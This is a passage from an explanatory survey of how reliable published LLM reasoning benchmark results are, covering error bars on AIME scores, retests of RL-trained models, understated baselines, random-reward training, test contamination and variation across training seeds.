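All of this describes how a model would score on the same 30 questions again. But the examiners could have set 30 other questions of the same kind, and the model would have found some of those easier or harder. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool and splits the variance of a score into two parts. For right-or-wrong answers, the formula is:

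$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[x(1-x)]}{K}\right)$$

Here n is the number of questions, K is the number of answers per question, and x is the model's chance of solving a question drawn from the pool. The first term comes from the choice of questions and the second from the sampling of answers. Only the second shrinks as K grows.

The retest figures for R1-Distill are enough to estimate both parts:

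1. With one answer per question, the two terms in the bracket add up to p(1 − p), where p is the average score. For p = 0.287 and 30 questions, the total standard deviation is √(0.287 × 0.713 / 30), or 8.26 points.
2. The sampling of answers contributes 4.8 points, the standard deviation across evaluation seeds.
3. Variances add, so the choice of questions contributes √(8.26² − 4.8²), or about 6.7 points.

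| Answers per question | From the answers | From the questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| 32 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 64 | 0.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

A score of 28.7 ± 0.6 would therefore measure the model's performance on the 2024 exam precisely, but its ability at this kind of mathematics only roughly. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes the same point about published error bars that come only from repeated runs on one set of questions. Those error bars are enough for the few people who care about those exact questions.

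Luck in the choice of questions affects comparisons between models less, provided both answer the same questions. A hard question tends to be hard for both models, so subtracting one model's result from the other's on each question, which is called pairing, cancels much of that luck. Wang gives figures for two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming tasks in HumanEval. With one answer per task and no pairing, a difference has to reach 11 points to be significant at the 5 percent level. Either pairing or averaging over many answers per task lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

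Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness. The developers' AIME scores for Oat-Zero and LIMO, two of the retested or surveyed models, came from one answer per question at that setting. In the 30-question example, a temperature of zero would make the model always right or always wrong on each of the 8 uncertain questions. Repeated tests would agree, but if the average stayed at 30 percent, the total standard deviation would still be 8.4 points. All of it would now come from the choice of questions, so averaging repeated tests could not reduce it.

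Extra questions reduce the uncertainty only if they differ enough from each other. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) drew 100 questions at a time from GSM-Symbolic, which turns school mathematics problems into templates and varies the names and numbers. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 points when the 100 questions came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants of each of ten templates.

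Small tests also make error bars unreliable. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that those based on the normal distribution are usually much too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. In an extreme case from the retest, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model scored 0.0 ± 0.0 on AIME 2024, which taken literally would mean that the model is certain to fail every future question.

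### Open-RS2 and DeepScaleR against their baseline

For the retest, Hochlehnert and colleagues used one type of GPU and one framework, and set temperature and top-p to what worked best for each model. They added AIME 2025 and two more mathematics tests, Minerva and OlympiadBench. They ran each model ten times on the AIME and AMC tests and three times on the others. They also tested every baseline themselves instead of relying on published scores, some of which were too low.

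The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. In the retest, Open-RS2 averaged 31.3 on AIME 2024 with a standard deviation of 7.7, compared with 28.7 and 4.8 for R1-Distill. Both are averages of ten evaluations, so the standard error of the difference is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{4.8^2}{10} + \frac{7.7^2}{10}} \approx 2.9$$

The gain of 2.6 points is 0.9 standard errors. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large more than a third of the time.

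DeepScaleR averaged 37.0 with a standard deviation of 6.6. The standard error of its difference from the baseline is √(4.8²/10 + 6.6²/10), or 2.6. Its gain of 8.3 points is therefore 3.2 standard errors. If the two models were equally accurate, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in 200.

The standard deviations are rough estimates because they come from only ten scores. Wang shows that computing the variance for each question separately, then combining the results, gives a far more accurate estimate from the same answers. The imprecision matters little here, because even if Open-RS2's true standard deviation were 6.0, the figure for the related model Open-RS1, the gain would still be only 1.1 standard errors.

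The same calculation for other models trained from R1-Distill gives a less tidy picture. The figures after "±" are standard deviations.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Gain in standard errors | AIME 2025 | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill | 28.7 ± 4.8 | | 22.3 ± 5.2 | |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 0.1 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | −0.5 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 0.9 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 0.2 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 0.5 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 0.9 |
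| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 1.4 | 24.0 ± 4.1 | 0.8 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 2.6 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 0.7 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 3.7 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 2.3 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 3.2 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 3.7 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly, but the evidence for FastCuRL seems nearly as strong. FastCuRL's gain on AIME 2024 is clearer than DeepScaleR's, its gain on AIME 2025 passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it scored slightly higher than DeepScaleR on AMC 2023, MATH500 and OlympiadBench. The evidence for STILL-3 is weaker. With nine models compared against one baseline, its gap of 2.6 standard errors could easily be due to chance, and the gap nearly vanished on AIME 2025.

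Every gain also depends on one estimate of the baseline. Zhu and colleagues measured 31.2 for R1-Distill on AIME 2024, under somewhat different conditions. Against that figure, Open-RS2 would gain 0.1 points and DeepScaleR would gain 5.8, which is still about 2.7 standard errors.

One of the paper's arguments uses too strict a test for all these models. A chart compares the improvements with the spread of single R1-Distill evaluations, and according to its caption, the methods do not significantly outperform the baseline because the improvements fall within that spread. DeepScaleR's average of 37.0 is only 1.7 standard deviations above the baseline's average, but an average of ten evaluations should be judged by the standard error.

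### Larger gains from base models, and a weaker year

Reinforcement learning raised scores much more for models that had not already been trained on R1's answers. The table shows average scores for 7-billion-parameter models trained from two Qwen base models, and for Qwen's own instruction-tuned versions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math base | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
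| With SimpleRL-Zoo | 22.7 | 10.7 | 76.9 |
| With LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| With Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math instruct | 15.7 | 10.7 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5 base | 3.3 | 0.0 | 64.6 |
| With SimpleRL-Zoo | 14.0 | 4.3 | 77.9 |
| With Open Reasoner Zero | 19.7 | 15.7 | 83.9 |
| Qwen2.5 instruct | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 |

The gains of 12 to 19 points on MATH500 are much larger than evaluation variance. Hochlehnert and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction tuning often did better, with Open Reasoner Zero as the exception. Their point holds for the Math models on MATH500, but on AIME 2024 all three RL-trained versions beat the instruct model.

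LIMR's results on the two exams are the hardest to reconcile. It gained 10.0 points on AIME 2024, more than six standard errors, but lost 0.9 on AIME 2025. Oat-Zero gained 7.3 points on the 2024 exam and 0.1 on the 2025 exam. The paper interprets this as overfitting, in that the training recipes suited the older exam better than mathematics in general. Memorization could also contribute. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of a related training method, describes models that can complete half of the AIME 2024 questions from memory because part of the exam was in their pretraining data.

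A third possibility is luck in which questions each exam contains, which ten evaluations on the same exam do not reduce. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports results for a newer 4-billion-parameter model on four years of AIME, with 16 answers per question. Reinforcement learning raised its score by 8.1 points on the 2022 exam, 5.4 on 2023, 10.6 on 2024 and 13.1 on 2025. The same training therefore produced gains that differ by more than a factor of two depending on the exam year, and here the largest gain was on 2025.

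Overfitting may still plausibly explain why LIMR's gain disappeared. But DeepScaleR and Open Reasoner Zero gained almost as much on AIME 2025 as on AIME 2024, so overfitting is not a general property of reinforcement learning.

### One trained model behind each score

The retest covers 2025 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the sizes of these effects may not carry over to larger or newer models. If a model solves nearly every question, its score varies little, since p(1 − p) is close to zero when p is close to 1. The variation would return on a harder test where the same model solves about half the questions.

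Each method's score also comes from only one trained model. Ten evaluations of DeepScaleR can't show whether the same recipe would work as well with a new training seed.

The same limit applies to the paper's broader conclusion that supervised fine-tuning generalizes better than reinforcement learning. Supervised models improved a great deal. OpenThinker, for example, scored 30.5 and 26.0 on the two AIME exams, against 12.3 and 7.3 for Qwen2.5 instruct. But it was trained on answers written by R1, a far stronger model, while most of the RL-trained models in the first comparison started from a model that had already been trained on such answers. The two groups therefore differ in their starting points and teacher models as well as in the training method.

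Choosing the best temperature for each model is a sensible way to avoid penalizing any of them, but it can reintroduce the best-of-k effect. If 11 temperatures were equally good for R1-Distill and each was evaluated ten times, the highest of the 11 mean scores would still be about 2.4 points too high on average.

### Averages over 32 or more answers

In early 2025, published AIME scores were based on between 1 and 64 answers per question. Averages over many answers were easy to find in 2026, and some authors also measured the remaining uncertainty.

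Gkountouras and colleagues train a model on its own majority answers, without an answer key, and score it on 32 answers per question. They evaluated several trained models again with two more seeds, and the standard deviation across the three scores was 0.7 to 1.2 points on AIME 2024. They therefore treat differences of a point or less on a 30-question exam as noise. With a single answer per question, the standard deviation would be √32 times larger, or 4 to 7 points, which agrees well with the 2025 retest.

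They also estimated how much uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, using a bootstrap that resamples the questions and averages the difference between the two models on each one. After training on AMC questions, their model scored 2.5 points higher on AIME 2025, with a 95 percent interval from −1.9 to +6.8. If scores vary between evaluation seeds as much as they did on AIME 2024, the sampling of answers accounts for less than half of the variance in that estimate. Most of the rest comes from having only 30 questions. On the 2024 and 2025 exams combined, the gain was 4.7 points, with an interval from 2.0 to 7.7. On 29 questions from AIME 2026, which the model could not have seen in pretraining, the gain was 1.0 point, too small to distinguish from noise.

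*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) averages each score over 1,024 answers per question. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 15.7 to 33.5 on AIME 2024 and from 12.0 to 24.0 on AIME 2025. Averaging over that many answers keeps the standard deviation due to sampling to at most 0.3 points per score, so the difference between the 17.8-point gain on AIME 2024 and the 12.0-point gain on AIME 2025 must come from the questions.

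Rankings can also change with the exam. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares three models trained from the same base with different rewards, using 32 answers per question. All three beat the base model on AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026. The one trained with a reward model for chat scored highest on the 2024 exam, and the one trained on checkable mathematics scored highest on the other two.

Some papers still average over fewer answers. *Residual Advantage* (2026) uses eight answers per question, but it covers three training seeds and states that its "±" is a standard deviation, not a standard error. On a 30-question exam, eight answers leave an evaluation standard deviation of about 1.7 points in each run if the model varies as much as R1-Distill did. Averaging over the three runs reduces this to about 1 point, roughly what 24 answers from a single trained model would give. The three runs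 also show how much results vary between training seeds.

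## Understated baselines and random rewards

An improvement is the difference between two scores, so a starting score that is too low inflates it as much as a final score that is too high. The retest by Hochlehnert's team had already turned up some baselines of this kind. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, looked for the problem in seven widely shared papers, most of which reported large gains from training without an answer key. (Prabhu was also an author of the retest.)

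They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with the score in the developer's official release or in the retest. Most of the papers reported a much lower score, which made it unclear how much the training had achieved. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model does on a better test.

One of the seven was *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), whose figures appear below. A summary by the blog Baobao Algorithm Notes, *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, lists the objections to the other six:

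- *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* rewards a model for being confident. The untrained model often failed to follow the required answer format on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With the usual format, it scored higher than the trained model.
- *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* also uses the model's own certainty. Its trained model did not beat the official score of the untrained one.
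- *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* reports a rise from 36.0 to 73.6 on MATH500, but tested the model differently before and after training.
- VeriFree, which trains without an answer checker, made its comparison at temperature 0, a setting that the documentation for its Qwen3 models advises against.
- *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization* used a very low temperature, which may have lowered the baseline.
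- *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* gives starting scores well below those that other groups measured.

Some of the official scores come from prompts that include a few solved examples, while the papers' prompts included none. Chandak and colleagues concede that this comparison is not fully fair, but they argue that training should at least beat an improvement that requires no training.

### The figures for one paper

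Shao's team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized for mathematics, with GRPO and several different rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4 on MATH500 in their evaluation but 64.3 in the retest. Two other papers reported 63.6 and 64.8. The last column below shows how much of each gain remains if the model started at 64.3.

| What earned a reward | Published gain | Final score | Gain over 64.3 |
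|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 78.5 | 14.2 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 | 76.5 | 12.2 |
| The correct answer, with one training question | 26.0 | 75.4 | 11.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 73.5 | 9.2 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 | 70.8 | 6.5 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 | 63.2 | −1.1 |

Random rewards produce 74 percent of the gain from correct rewards when measured against the published baseline, but only 46 percent against the higher one. The format reward produces no gain over the higher baseline, although an earlier version of the paper reported a gain of 16.4 points for it, which would put it slightly above 64.3. The 7.7-point lead of correct rewards over random ones stays the same because it compares two trained models.

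However, the last column mixes scores from two different test setups. In a discussion of the analysis on LessWrong, one reader noted that a better test might raise the trained models' scores by the same amount. The critics agreed that retesting every model would be ideal, but said that as far as they knew the papers had not released their trained models. The reader then concluded that the papers gave too little evidence for their claims. That conclusion seems right, and it is weaker than saying the claims are false.

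The same reader noted that Qwen's developers had reported only 55.4 for this model. The critics replied that this score was for the full MATH benchmark, of which MATH500 is a sample. But the standard deviation from sampling 500 questions is only about 2 points, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain a gap of 9. Differences in prompting probably explain more of the gap, and it is hard to call any one of these scores the correct baseline.

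### How test settings lower a baseline

A program that checks mathematics answers usually looks for the final answer in a fixed place, such as a box. If an untrained model solves 65 percent of the problems but puts its answer in the box only 76 percent of the time, its score is 0.65 × 0.76, or 49.4 percent. Training the model to use the box every time raises the score to 65 percent, though the model solves no new problems.

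The choice of answer checker also affects the measured score. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites an audit of four configurations of common mathematics checkers, which accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. It also describes an experiment with partly wrong rewards in which Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82 to 72.02 on MATH500. Shao's team measured a starting score of 41.6 for the same model, and it was 64.6 in the retest. The improvement is therefore about 67, 30 or 7 points, depending on the baseline.

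Chat templates can have a similar effect. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen's official template substantially lowered the scores of its base models, which had not learned to use it. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the score it had without the template.

Temperature can produce an illusory gain because reinforcement learning often makes a model's outputs less varied. At a high temperature, the untrained model sometimes picks an unlikely token that spoils its answer, and the trained model does so less often. Lowering the temperature might have helped the untrained model just as much.

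In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team reported that their results held across several prompts, but that the untrained model was extremely sensitive to the prompt. Using meaningless placeholder text as the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points, to 68.8, only 2 points below the model trained on random rewards. This comparison slightly favors the prompt, since the team singled it out for its high score, and the trained model might also do better with it.

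### Habits that random rewards strengthen

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Wrong-answer rewards also helped the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models. On Llama and OLMo models, random and wrong-answer rewards nearly always left scores roughly unchanged or lowered them. Understated baselines may explain much of the gain on Qwen, but they don't explain why the other families didn't improve.

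The team's explanation is based on how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes Python code. Before this training, it did so in 65 percent of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Answers with code were right 60.9 percent of the time and answers without it 28.0 percent. After training on random rewards, up to 95.6 percent of answers contained code. If both accuracies had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised the score to 0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0, or about 59.5, which accounts for about 10 of the 21.4 points gained.

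The team also tested the habit directly by making every answer begin with a sentence about using Python. Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4 to 64.4 and its 1.5-billion-parameter version's from 36.2 to 60.4. The paper on training with a single example reported a 37.6-point gain on that smaller model, and a prompt alone could have supplied about two-thirds of it. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8 to 15.2 and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B's from 41.6 to 22.2.

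It is less obvious how a coin flip could strengthen any habit. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a random reward pushes each token's probability up as often as down. Shao and colleagues suggested that clipping upsets this balance:

1. The program makes several updates on one batch of answers, during which each token's probability drifts away from its old value.
2. Once the probability is more than 20 percent above the old value, clipping cancels further upward pushes but not downward ones. More than 20 percent below, it cancels downward pushes but not upward ones.
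3. A token with an old probability of 0.85 would have to pass 1.02 to reach the upper limit, which is impossible. It can fall below the lower limit of 0.68, where only upward pushes remain.
4. A token with an old probability of 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024, and from there only downward pushes remain.

Tokens that were already likely therefore become more likely on average. This helps a model whose usual behavior works well and does little for other models.

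### The dispute over clipping

The first version of *Spurious Rewards* left the exact mechanism to future work, but the February 2026 revision presents clipping bias as the explanation. In the team's own tests, random rewards gave no reliable gain without clipping, although scores in individual runs could rise or fall by chance.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found partial support for this. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with two algorithms that follow the true policy gradient more closely, and its performance stayed flat. Under GRPO, it improved with one seed and got worse with another. On a toy problem with two equally good choices, GRPO drifted toward whichever choice was more likely at the start. So the bias toward likely choices seems real, but it doesn't reliably improve mathematics scores.

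Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found nearly the opposite of Shao's result. In their runs on the same model, scores often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2 percent of tokens, which they considered too few to cause the gains. Both teams saw large differences between runs, so a handful of runs per condition is unlikely to settle whether clipping causes the gains.

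Chen's team proposed instead that random rewards help models that are already strong. Take a group of G answers of which n are correct. With correct rewards, the right answers together receive an advantage of n(G − n)/G before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The expected loss from replacing these rewards with coin flips is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

For 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when either 14 or 2 are right, so it is smaller for a strong model but also for a very weak one. The loss always equals the whole advantage that correct rewards would have given, so on average nothing is left to favor right answers. The formula may help explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they improve.

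Their experiments are more informative than the formula. A version of Llama trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1 rose from 65.6 to 76.6 on MATH500 within 100 steps of training with random rewards, so the effect is not limited to Qwen. Training without clipping then became unstable, and the model's score fell. Part of the gain could reflect another low baseline, since the team limited answers to 8,192 tokens and models of this kind write long answers.

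### Test questions in the training data

Wu and colleagues had a simpler explanation, that Qwen had already seen the test questions. Developers train language models on huge numbers of web pages, and some of those pages contain benchmark problems with their solutions. To look for signs of this, the team gave models the first 60 percent of each question and counted how often the models reproduced the rest word for word.

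| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the correct final answer to 53.6 percent of the truncated MATH500 questions, against 2.4 percent for Llama. This strongly suggests that the questions were in Qwen's training data. Such contamination may help explain why LIMR and Oat-Zero, both trained from Qwen2.5-Math, improved on AIME 2024 in the retest but not on AIME 2025. Shao's results show a similar pattern. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 exam, while the weak and spurious rewards changed the 2025 score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

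Wu's team then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic, which the model could not have memorized. Correct rewards led to steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, with marginal gains at best, and rewarding only wrong answers made performance collapse. The team concluded that contamination, not mathematical ability, caused the gains on MATH500.

The contamination is well supported, but the arithmetic experiment changed more than whether the questions were new. Its problems required long decimal calculations instead of varied reasoning, and its reward measured how close an answer was instead of marking it right or wrong. Shao's team also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in benchmark questions, which it could not do by recalling answers alone. The model may have memorized some solutions and learned a useful method from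 others.

Other results are consistent with contamination. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) reports that training with random rewards on another set of synthetic arithmetic problems did not improve the model and often made it worse. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), training on incorrect rewards substantially raised the scores of the newer Qwen3-8B, but not those of Llama or OLMo models.

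### Gains on problems the model had never seen

Contamination can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that random rewards improved an OLMo-2 model's performance on synthetic arithmetic problems. Shao's team had seen no gains from random rewards in that model family.

They compared two saved versions of the model, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly after the start of mid-training, a stage with more carefully selected data. Both learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. When the answers came from the later version, its accuracy rose by an average of 13.7 points, compared with 2.9 for the earlier version. Since the answers and rewards were identical, the difference must come from the models. This counts against any explanation based only on how many of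 the rewarded answers are correct.

The later model's best run rose from 13.5 to 80.0 percent with answers from the earlier version, but the average gain over 16 runs was only 4.5 points. That run contributed 4.2 points (66.5 / 16) to the average, and the other 15 runs gained an average of about 0.4 points. A single training run would most likely have shown no effect, which may be why earlier experiments on OLMo found none.

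In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23 percent. They see this as evidence that the model already had an ability it was not using. But the instruction also specifies how to write the final answer, so some of these runs may have learned only the format.

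### When the base model decides the result

The choice of base model can decide a result, much as the choice of simulated robot did in Henderson's experiments. Shao and colleagues tried two published methods on all ten of their models. One method trains on the model's majority answers, and the other trains on a single example. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but rarely on the others. At the time, many papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning used only Qwen.

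Haoze Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, propose more generally that surprising findings of this kind depend on how well the model can already do the task, which they measure by whether at least one of several sampled answers is right. If so, a method could work for Qwen on mathematics and fail for the same model on a less familiar task. Researchers would then need to test the method on a second kind of task as well as a second model family.

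Some later work tests several model families, with mixed results. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved factual recall in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, and that PPO and GRPO performed about equally well. But *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), which trains models to search for information, found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score fell from 52.3 at step 100 to 44.4 at step 300 under ordinary GRPO, while it rose from 51.2 to 54.3 under the paper's own method. A comparison at step 100 would have favored GRPO by about a point.

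The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including random rewards as a control. If a new reward does no better than a random one, its gain probably comes from the base model or the test setup. *Olmo 3* (2025) used this control to check for contamination. Random rewards did not raise the model's scores, which the paper took as a sign that test questions had been removed from the training data. Mao's results make both a gain and the lack of one harder to interpret, since random rewards can help on new problems and may help in only a few runs out of many.

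## Language models trained again from different seeds

Most of the language-model scores so far came from one trained model per method. Mao's team did 16 runs per condition, however, and several other groups have now trained language models repeatedly. They report standard deviations from less than half a point to more than four points.

### Fifty pretraining runs

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied how much the seed matters in pretraining, which starts from random weights. They trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They added nine new runs per size to an existing one, for ten seeds per size and fifty runs in total. Every run used the same text collection, code and hyperparameters. The seed changed the starting weights and the order of the data. It also changed which documents shared a training sequence, because the program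 shuffles documents before joining them.

On four of the eight multiple-choice tests, accuracy at each model size was mostly stable across seeds, and larger models did better than smaller ones. On the other four, models of every size did no better than guessing, so agreement between seeds there is little evidence of stability.

Models with similar accuracy still gave different answers. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two models always choose the same answer and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. By the end of training, kappa between models trained from different seeds was about 0.5. On a test with four equally common answers, chance agreement is 25 percent, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two models agree on 62.5 percent of the questions (0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75) and differ on the other 37.5 percent, even if their total scores are equal.

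Two of the fifty runs went wrong, both at 410 million parameters. Their training error jumped and their test scores dropped. According to a model that the team fitted to the final scores, one run was 2.8 standard deviations below the average for its size and the other only about 0.6 below. These figures don't show how many points were lost. If nine runs score the same and the tenth scores lower, the tenth is always about three standard deviations below the average, whether it lost two points or twenty.

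Statistics of the weights distinguished the two bad runs long before their scores fell. But the team needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict the final score reliably, which is too late to save much computation by stopping a bad run.

Two failures in ten runs are consistent with a true failure rate between about 3 and 56 percent. None of the forty smaller runs failed this way, but ten runs at one size are too few to show that larger models fail more often.

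### Reinforcement learning runs that agreed within two points

After pretraining, researchers usually repeat only the last stage. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to solve competitive programming problems. A program earned the reward if it passed a set of tests, and the team varied how large the test inputs could be. Larger inputs made the tests stricter because slow programs could no longer pass. The team trained each model size with three seeds at each of three levels of strictness.

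The paper's seed analysis doesn't specify what the seed changed. All runs of a given model size started from the same fine-tuned model, so the seed probably affected the order of the problems and the sampling of answers.

After 6,000 steps, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 61.7 ± 0.5 percent of the problems when trained with the loosest of the three rewards and 61.6 ± 0.2 percent with the strictest, where "±" marks the standard deviation across seeds. Zheng and colleagues give these deviations as below 0.5 points for the larger model and 0.7 to 1.0 for the smaller one. In a figure caption, they describe the scores as results on the hard problems, but the models failed on about 55 to 58 percent of those, so the scores must cover the whole benchmark.

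Results on the hard problems varied more:

| Outcome on hard problems, 32B model | Loosest reward | Strictest reward |
|---|---|---|
| Program too slow or too large | 17.3 ± 1.3% | 8.7 ± 0.9% |
| Program wrong | 37.5 ± 0.7% | 49.0 ± 3.3% |

With ten answers to each of 123 hard problems, evaluation variance could account for a standard deviation of at most 1.4 points. The standard deviation of 3.3 points for wrong programs therefore probably includes real differences between training runs. Three seeds are still enough for the paper's main claim, because the shift from slow programs to wrong ones is large relative to the standard errors. The difference in slow programs is about nine times its standard error, and the difference in wrong programs is about six times its standard error.

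Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, report similar agreement for OpenThoughts-Agent, an open project that trains models to carry out tasks on a computer. They compared three reinforcement learning runs of an 8-billion-parameter model. Average scores ranged from 20.2 to 21.8 on the main benchmarks and from 26.5 to 28.5 on the others. Reinforcement learning had raised the average on the main benchmarks by about 5 points, so the gain is unlikely to be the result of a lucky run.

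However, this was not strictly a test of seeds, because the three runs differed in the training step at which the team saved the model and, in one case, in the learning rate. Raoof and colleagues mention no change of seed. They call their estimate conservative because differences in settings should, if anything, widen the spread. The learning-rate change is also unclear, since the run with the changed rate used 5 × 10⁻⁶, the same value that the list of hyperparameters gives for the main run.

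Scores on single benchmarks differ more between runs than the averages do. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks, the model scored 6.7 before reinforcement learning and 13.5, 8.6 and 12.4 after the three runs. The gain is about 7, 2 or 6 points depending on the run, although some of that difference comes from variation in the evaluation.

A two-point spread also limits what the project can conclude about training data. The team trained once on each of eight data sources, and the average scores ranged from 14.1 to 21.7. The best source is 4.3 points ahead of the next, which looks like a real lead. The sources ranked third to seventh all scored between 15.1 and 16.2, and their order could easily change in another set of runs.

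### A fine-tuning run that fell by 7.5 points

Results can still vary widely between seeds when every run starts from the same model. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with about 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek, using supervised training on written examples rather than reinforcement learning. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. The seed set the random starting values in those matrices and the order of the examples.

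Three training runs with different seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same 1,000 questions, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Each model always gave its most probable answer, so random sampling of answers did not contribute to the spread.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that seed noise was larger than the effect of every change they had tried to the data or the training recipe. They measure seed noise as the range between the best and worst seeds, which was 7.7 points. The largest effect they compare with it was 6.3 points, which is more than the standard deviation of 4.4 points but still weak evidence. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 4.4, or 6.2 points, so two runs of the same recipe would often differ by that much.

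Adding a second phase of training changed accuracy by 6.9 points (p = 0.0008). This effect held up because it was measured across 15 separately trained models rather than from single runs.

The low score came almost entirely from the logic questions, where accuracy was 56.2 and 54.0 in the two good runs and 35.6 in the bad one. The overall score appears to weight mathematics, common sense and logic equally. If so, the average of the mathematics and common sense scores was 86.2, 85.3 and 87.6 for the three runs in the same order, with a standard deviation of only about 1.2 points.

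The logic questions ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown, and the logic score averages the model's success on the three kinds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report that changing the seed cut the share of true statements the model recognized from 84.7 to 17.3 percent, because it began answering "unknown" instead. That 67-point drop lowers the logic score by about 22 points and the overall score by about 7.5, which is the size of the fall in the bad run. The 4.4 points therefore mostly reflect how easily a different seed can change the model's answers to one kind of question, and shouldn't be taken as typical of fine-tuning at this size.

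The behavior the training was meant to produce barely changed. All three models reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words.

### A new method on three seeds

Training-seed variance matters most when the claimed improvement is small. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (Cao, Wen and Chen, 2026) proposes Cue-GRPO, a version of GRPO. Ordinary GRPO gives every right answer in a group the same advantage, so a common way of solving a problem gets more total credit than a rare one. Cue-GRPO sorts the right answers by the mathematical steps they contain and shifts credit toward the rarer kinds to keep the model's solutions varied, which should help when it can make many attempts.

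The team measured this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 90 AIME problems, generating 256 answers to each. With seed 42, which they used for the main experiment, Cue-GRPO beat GRPO by 1.0 point at pass@1 and by 4.4 points at pass@256.

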